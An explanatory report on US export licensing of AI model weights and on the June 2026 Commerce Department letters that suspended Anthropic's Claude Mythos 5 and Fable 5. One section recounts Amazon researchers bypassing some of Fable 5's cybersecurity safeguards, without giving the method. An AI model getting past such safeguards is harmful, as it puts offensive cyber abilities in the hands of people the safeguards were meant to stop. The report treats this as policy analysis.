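# US export licences and the release of frontier AI models abroad

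## How US export licensing works

A US developer can normally release an AI model on its website and sell access across most of the world without an export licence. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest and most powerful models in June 2026, faced no export restrictions when they came out, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department can change this for a single company within hours by issuing an order, as it did for Anthropic on 12 June.

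An export licence is the Commerce Department's permission for a particular export that the rules would otherwise forbid. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, decides who gets one. Congress gave BIS most of its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

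An item can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without needing a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, nearly every item inside the United States and every US-origin item abroad is "subject to the EAR", with exclusions for such things as published information. This includes the unpublished weights of an American model, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a copy. But an item needs a licence only if another part of the EAR requires one, and for AI those requirements have applied mostly to hardware. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes the rules on chips as nearly all of export control law's application to AI before June 2026.

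### What counts as an export, and who counts as foreign

BIS gives the word "export" a wide meaning, and several of its relatives matter to a company whose product is a file.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically | A San Francisco developer copies a model's weights to a data centre in Ireland. |
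| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The developer's Irish subsidiary sends the weights on to Singapore. |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A Japanese cloud company passes its copy of the weights to a Japanese robot maker. |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS treats as an export to that person's country | A developer in Seattle shows controlled training code to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa. |
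| Foreign person | Anyone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident or protected individual (such as a refugee), and any entity not organised under US law | A German researcher on a work visa at a US laboratory is a foreign person; a German colleague with a green card is not. |

For a deemed export, BIS uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. A release also requires that the foreign person receive the technology or source code, through an inspection that reveals it or a spoken or written exchange, so working in the same building as a controlled file is not enough.

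Under one exclusion, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts it end to end to a federal standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China). An encrypted backup of a model's weights in Frankfurt could qualify. Running the model there is much harder to fit under the exclusion, because the server must decrypt the weights to use them. A company that sends someone a password, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release of the technology, needs the same authorisation as it would for the technology itself.

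### How an item comes under control

The first route to a licence requirement is the Commerce Control List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) catalogue of sensitive items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives a broad category and the letter a type of item. In 3A090, an entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. BIS created an entry for model weights, 4E091, in a January 2025 rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

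An entry on the list gives reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the exporter checks those reasons against a Country Chart to see whether the destination requires a licence. The same item may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and exporters can usually ship them without a licence unless the destination is under embargo or a separate rule bars the customer or the use.

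Those separate rules are the second route. End-user controls depend on who receives the item. The best known is the Entity List, on which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. End-use controls depend on what the item will be used for. Since 19 November 2026, for example, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and infers that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask who the data centre's customers are.

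Some controlled exports do not require a licence application. A licence exception is a standing authorisation in the EAR for exports that would otherwise need a licence, and any exporter that meets its conditions can use it. License Exception TSR, for example, allows certain exports of technology and software once the exporter has a written assurance about what will happen to them. The exporter decides whether it qualifies and is liable if it gets this wrong.

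### From application to decision

An exporter that cannot use a licence exception applies for a licence, normally through the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 750* (March 2026 text) sets out the rest of the procedure, with time counted in calendar days. The count starts when BIS registers the application. If the application has defects that BIS cannot resolve with the applicant, BIS returns it, and resubmitting it restarts the count.

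BIS has nine days to complete its initial review. Its officials check the classification and ask for missing documents. They may then return the application because the export needs no licence, decide the case themselves, or refer it to other departments. They consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types of application. Defense is concerned mainly with items that BIS controls for national security and regional stability, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. State covers all of these areas, along with missile technology, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. A department has ten days to point out missing information and thirty to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department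 that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department sends no reasoned recommendation within thirty days, BIS may treat it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides first. A dissenting department can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by vote, then to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

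| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's first pass and referral | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from the departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

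BIS must resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days of registration. An applicant can still wait much longer, because the count stops at times, such as while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, while officials check a foreign recipient, or while they seek assurances from a foreign government.

An approval often comes with conditions, such as a limit on which nationalities may see the technology, and the exporter must pass these on in writing to the parties they bind. When BIS decides to deny an application, it first sends an intent-to-deny letter within five days, giving its reasons and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces a change of mind within 45 days of the letter, the denial becomes final, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

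Actual processing times have grown. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 the year before, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The report notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. In fiscal 2023 the average was 38 days. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications that year and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The same article puts the average for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK at 76 days in the first half of 2025.

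Exporters report worse delays. In a 2026 survey of technology exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 58% reported review times averaging over 180 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* acknowledges that semiconductor exports weigh heavily in the sample, so the figure is a poor guide to licensing as a whole. The US-China Business Council (2026) also surveyed companies with a particular stake in the subject and received reports of applications pending for one to two years.

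These accounts may be easier to reconcile than they look, because the official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. An application that has waited a year does not raise the average until BIS decides it. In a July 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. An AI developer that needed a licence could not safely assume it would have a decision by day 90.

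### Granting a licence and removing a licence requirement

A report that the government has "cleared" an export can mean either of two things, which have different effects. One is that BIS has granted a licence, which permits the item, end use and parties in the application, generally for four years and subject to any conditions. A licence to supply technology to a foreign company also covers that company's permanent foreign employees at the licensed site, unless a condition narrows it or an employee is on a proscribed list. The licence requirement stays in force throughout. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the licence without notice, and a false statement in the application voids it from the date of issue.

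If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removes a licence requirement, exporters no longer need its permission for the exports that the requirement covered. Suppose a developer needed a licence to send a model's weights to any foreign customer. With a licence naming a British bank, the developer could supply that bank but would have to apply again to supply a French one. If BIS removed the requirement, the developer could supply both. Under Part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), exporters are also released from the conditions of earlier licences once the items can be exported without one, although they remain liable for earlier violations. The items stay subject to the EAR, so BIS can impose a requirement on them again.

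The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2008) clarified in a rule that a party cannot proceed with an export already in transit once BIS informs the party that a licence is required.

### Weights, prompts and open models

These rules fit a model's weights fairly well, since weights are a file that a company can copy, send or withhold. But most people who use a model never receive that file. When a user in Madrid types a prompt, it travels over the internet to a server, which uses the weights to compute an answer and sends back only text, so the weights stay on the server. Lawyers call this remote access, and they disagree about whether it is an export.

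A control on weights alone would therefore not affect ordinary foreign users, as Rozenshtein points out. It would affect the developer's own staff, since a foreign engineer in California with access to the weights could receive a deemed export. It would also affect a developer that wanted to put a copy in a foreign data centre to serve customers there faster, even if those customers only sent prompts.

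The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off access for a user, a country or everyone. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Technology and software that a company has made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for instance by posting them on an open website, count as "published" and fall outside the EAR. A licence requirement on closed weights therefore does not automatically apply to published weights. BIS has made exceptions to this exclusion before. For example, computer files that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm's frame or receiver remain subject to the EAR after someone posts them online.

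A legal exception of that kind for model weights would still be hard to enforce after publication. The lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. A later order to the developer cannot recall the copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can obey such an order the same day.

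In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department tells an individual company that it now needs a licence for the transactions the letter describes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one without public notice and comment. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that it can also do so without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

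## Licences for model weights and the rule of January 2025

Weights are the part of an AI model that fits export law most easily. Like the technical drawings for a jet engine, they pass from a sender to a recipient in a particular country, and those facts help decide whether an export needs a licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time. It did so in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

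The January 2025 rule dealt mostly with chips, but BIS gave several reasons for controlling weights as well. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output, so the design and code alone are of little use to an adversary. The design and code are also often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Finally, having the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a chemical weapon, for example.

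Because weights are easy to copy, BIS reasoned that if one set reached the wrong hands, it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading around the world. A licence requirement does little to prevent theft directly, so BIS tried to reduce that risk by setting security conditions for the places where legitimate recipients stored the weights.

### What 4E091 covered

The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single step of calculation. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular task, but not collecting and curating the training data.

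BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. It cited research showing that, for a given model design, more compute goes with better performance. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they can tell then whether a model will fall under the control. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

The January 2025 rule set the threshold at 10^26 training operations partly because a lower one seemed futile. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

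BIS left out three groups of models:

- **Open-weight models.** BIS judged that, for now, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It pointed to small companies building on open models and to independent researchers studying their safety. It knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time.
- **Modified open-weight models.** A company could train a published model further and keep its own version closed, within a limit on the added training. The limit was 2×10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
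- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** An adversary who can download a better model has no reason to steal a worse one. The line therefore moved: as open models improved, 4E091 would cover fewer closed ones.

The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. BIS wanted foreign customers to be able to use advanced models while it controlled where the weights were stored.

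### Countries, companies and foreign-made weights

The licence requirement applied to every destination, including close allies. BIS eased much of the burden with a licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which depended on a list of the United States and 18 other places. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had looked for places whose governments work to prevent diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that serve shared interests. Poland, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland were not on the list.

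To receive weights under the exception, a company and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in listed places. The company could then hold the weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo (group D:5), if the storage site met the rule's security standards. Companies that did not qualify needed a licence, and BIS would presume denial if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed places. A separate provision let companies based in listed places show weights to their permanent foreign employees without a deemed-export licence.

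BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained abroad. It used a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because US-controlled technology went into making it. If a French laboratory trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, even if a factory in Taiwan had made the chips. The laboratory could still send the weights to a German company under the exception, but it would need a licence to send them to a Brazilian one. Further training on uncontrolled chips would not remove the weights from EAR control.

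A foreign company could also have tried to obtain weights through a subsidiary in the United States, since giving a file to an American company is not ordinarily an export. BIS addressed this by warning cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if they helped train a model above the threshold for a company headquartered outside the listed places, or for its US subsidiary. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation.

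### Three cases

Suppose a San Francisco developer has trained a closed model with 2×10^26 operations, and no open model matches it. The developer wants to copy the weights to its own data centre in Ireland. The copy is an export, and 4E091 requires a licence for it. If the data centre meets the security standards, the developer can use the exception without applying for a licence, because its headquarters are in a listed place and Ireland is neither Macau nor under an arms embargo. If the data centre does not meet the standards, the developer must apply, and BIS would presume approval. The exception would not cover an export to a Dublin data centre with an ultimate parent in Abu Dhabi, and BIS would presume denial.

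Suppose the developer wants a copy in Brazil. Brazil is not on the list, but the developer may use the exception for its own secure data centre there, because the exception depends on where the recipient of the weights is headquartered. A Brazilian cloud company in the same city would need a licence and would probably not get one. The exception is unavailable for a data centre in Shanghai, whoever owns it. It is less clear how BIS would have treated an American company's application to use its own site there, because the regulation bases the presumption of denial on headquarters, while BIS's explanation bases it on the destination.

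Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may send them anywhere without a licence under 4E091, however much compute went into training. Until then the weights are closed, so sending an early copy to a foreign partner would require a licence or an exception.

Whether 4E091 covers a modified version of a published model depends on how many training operations the modification adds. Suppose the best published model took 1.2×10^26 operations to train, and a company builds a private version of it. A quarter of that figure is 3×10^25, which is higher than the fixed allowance of 2×10^25 and so becomes the limit. The company could add 2.5×10^25 operations and export the result freely, but if it added 5×10^25, the new model would fall under 4E091.

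### Rescission and present status

No exporter had to work through these cases. BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until January 2026 for some of the security standards. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It also promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

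Accounts of the rule's status conflict because the formal change to the regulation's text took another eighteen months. On 12 August 2026, *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and its references to the AIA exception. The rule was still on the books that summer, although BIS was not enforcing it. This mattered to cautious exporters, who had only the agency's word that its position would not change.

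BIS repealed the rule in November 2026 as part of its new rule on remote access to chips. The investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the Federal Register citation and describes the repeal as formal. The repeal was easy to miss because the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), discusses chips and servers but not the Diffusion Rule or weights. A later alert from Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the new rule as restoring earlier licence requirements for chips, as one would expect if the worldwide requirement had been repealed.

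Repealing the whole rule also removes 4E091. A developer that wants to send closed weights to Ireland or Brazil today therefore doesn't need a licence because of how much compute it used. It may still need one because of an embargo, a restricted customer or use, or a letter from the Commerce Department.

### Would the threshold still work?

A future administration could bring back an entry like 4E091, and several other proposals for regulating AI also rely on training compute. Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that 10^26 operations would now be a poor threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

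The figure seems to fit 4E091's counting method fairly well. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after a model's initial training on text. BIS would have counted that too. So Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models to any company in Brazil without a licence, even with the rule in full force.

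The word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, noted that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, 4E091 would have covered the two models that the government moved against in June 2026 while missing others near the frontier.

McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

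Under any compute threshold, two laboratories could build equally capable models, yet only the less efficient one would need a licence. As a laboratory improves its algorithms, it can export more powerful models without a licence.

Lowering the compute threshold helps for a while. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take roughly 1.2×10^25 by December 2026, just above the threshold Anthropic proposes. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress, and less if progress is faster. McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms.

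A lower threshold would also cover more models that foreign developers can match, which is the objection that led BIS to choose 10^26 operations. To address this, BIS excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, but it defined that test in operations too, as the number needed to train a model as good as the best open one. That number depends on the algorithms used, and BIS observed that closed developers get more capability from the same compute. An efficient laboratory might therefore build a better model than any open one with fewer operations than the best open model took, and claim the exclusion.

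4E091 also left a gap in what counted as training. It did not count the work of collecting and curating data, so a developer who used a large model to write training material for a small one could argue that the large model's computation did not count towards the small model's total.

Outsiders would struggle to check any of this because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had generally been too high. Under the Diffusion Rule, exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. If a developer classified its own model as exempt, BIS would have needed access to the developer's records to check the classification.

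Compute still has the advantage that a developer knows the number early, whereas capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, and their results can change with further training or better tools. It seems more reasonable to use a compute threshold to decide which models officials should examine than to use it alone to decide which weights may leave the country. McCandlish likewise argued that regulators should look at what a model can do and at how fast AI is accelerating research. When the Commerce Department restricted particular models in June 2026, it named them in its letters to Anthropic.

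## The June 2026 order against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The order that took Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline was an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies, but it had never used one on an AI model. The letter reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the models' launch, and required a licence before any foreign person could access them. Commerce narrowed the requirement on 26 June and removed it on 30 June.

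### How an is-informed letter works

A company that receives an is-informed letter no longer has to work out whether it needs a licence. The requirement starts when the letter arrives, and exporting without the licence is then a violation, as it would be for an item on the Commerce Control List.

Commerce relied partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence. Under paragraph (a), a company needs a licence if it knows that its product is going to the military-intelligence services of certain countries. Under paragraph (b), as published on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website, a company without that knowledge also needs a licence if BIS informs it that there is an unacceptable risk of diversion.

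BIS does not need a public rulemaking for each letter because the general rule already exists. It published the military-intelligence controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (January 2021), and paragraph (b) of those controls lets it notify companies "individually by specific notice". Congress also exempted BIS's work under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies take public comments on a proposed rule and lets people challenge the result in court.

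A letter is much faster than a rule, and it gives foreign buyers no warning to stock up. It also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling. The public may never learn of the requirement unless the recipient discloses it or someone leaks the letter.

BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security. Broader public restrictions often follow. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and BIS published general controls on such chips that October. In April 2025 the government used the same method to stop sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed the decision in July.

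The letter to Anthropic covered a service that the public was already using and applied to every country, whereas the chip letters covered physical products and a limited set of destinations.

### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions. It considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. By early June, about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

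The administration had considered export controls on Mythos before the June launch. Officials became concerned when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to the model (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). Anthropic revoked the access, and the officials held off on imposing controls.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

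The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). One unnamed person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, in a report that Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

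A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", meaning one for a particular transaction, before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Those words come from a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

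Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans, and left its other models running. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

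Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but an application was unlikely to succeed because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Even if granted, a licence would have covered only the parties named in the application, making it poorly suited to a product with millions of users. Anthropic's realistic option was to persuade Commerce to change the letter.

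### The talks and the two later letters

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The next day Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined a working meeting at the Commerce Department, Dawn reported. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown took a leading part, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. US officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns.

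Lutnick sent the second letter to Brown on Friday 26 June. It introduced the name "Covered Models" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but relaxed the licence requirement only for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

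American organisations needed to be on the list because most large ones employ foreign nationals. Although an American company is not itself a foreign person, under the first letter Anthropic would have needed a licence for each of those employees to use Mythos 5. The second letter removed that requirement for the listed organisations. The table shows which models Anthropic needed a licence to supply to each group.

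| Recipient | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own foreign employees | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| Foreign employees of the listed organisations | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| All other foreign persons | Both models | Both models | Neither |

For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 without a licence but could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

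In the third letter, on Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls of 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public post in which he wrote that a "license is no longer required" for either model. Foreign customers therefore did not have to wait for Anthropic to obtain licences in their names.

Lutnick wrote in the letter that Anthropic had committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these and future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government. Reuters also saw the letter, and its account in DW lists the same three commitments.

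Anthropic announced more detailed plans the same day. It promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued Anthropic's existing work with the government. Lutnick's three commitments are much vaguer, and it is hard to tell what would count as a breach of them.

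Commerce kept the right to impose a licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to Spencer Fane. Lutnick seemed satisfied by September. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, he said the administration trusted Anthropic and added, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

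Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored the model for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad, though export rules no longer required it to.

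### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides trace the order to Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest version of the administration's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, that the administration had asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the risk as that of a working cyber weapon and the export order as a reluctant last resort. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'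 triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter of 12 June, the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The two reasons are compatible, because if someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, a foreign intelligence service with an ordinary account might get some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's vetted users.

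Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. On 12 June it said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. After further testing, it reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the most advanced result in Amazon's report.

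Anthropic also argued that the bypass had not reached anything dangerous. The company had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In its view, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards only for requests within this margin. Anthropic said that if a narrow bypass like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

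Anthropic has the stronger public argument about the severity of the bypass. It named the models it had tested, and the open letter from cybersecurity experts supported its position. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, had examined both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick sent the first letter, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The administration has published no technical assessment in reply. However, Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the outcome, and the account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

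It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem. The company did not address that claim in either of its two main statements. Within two and a half weeks of the order, it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That fits the administration's view that the company could have done more, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have done it in the hours or days before the order, or that the risk justified a worldwide shutdown in the meantime.

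The Washington Examiner gave a third explanation for the restrictions, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would fit the concern in the letter about Chinese military intelligence, but Sacks's account centres on the bypass of Fable 5.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under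 pressure, although the order it received, unlike the request to OpenAI, was backed by criminal penalties.

### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick cited two legal powers in the letter of 12 June. Both apply only if letting someone use a model over the internet can be an export, which many lawyers dispute. Each also has its own problems.

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence end user or serve a military-intelligence end use. The section covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a group of other countries that includes Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU.

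The definition of an end use covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing military items on certain US control lists, in support of a military-intelligence organisation. It may not cover searching a foreign power company's software for flaws. Commerce therefore has a stronger case if it relies on the risk that the models would reach a military-intelligence organisation, because the rule then applies whatever the organisation does with them.

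The main objection is that Commerce applied a power concerning particular countries to every foreign person. A hospital in Norway needed a licence, and so did a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence regardless of country or end use.

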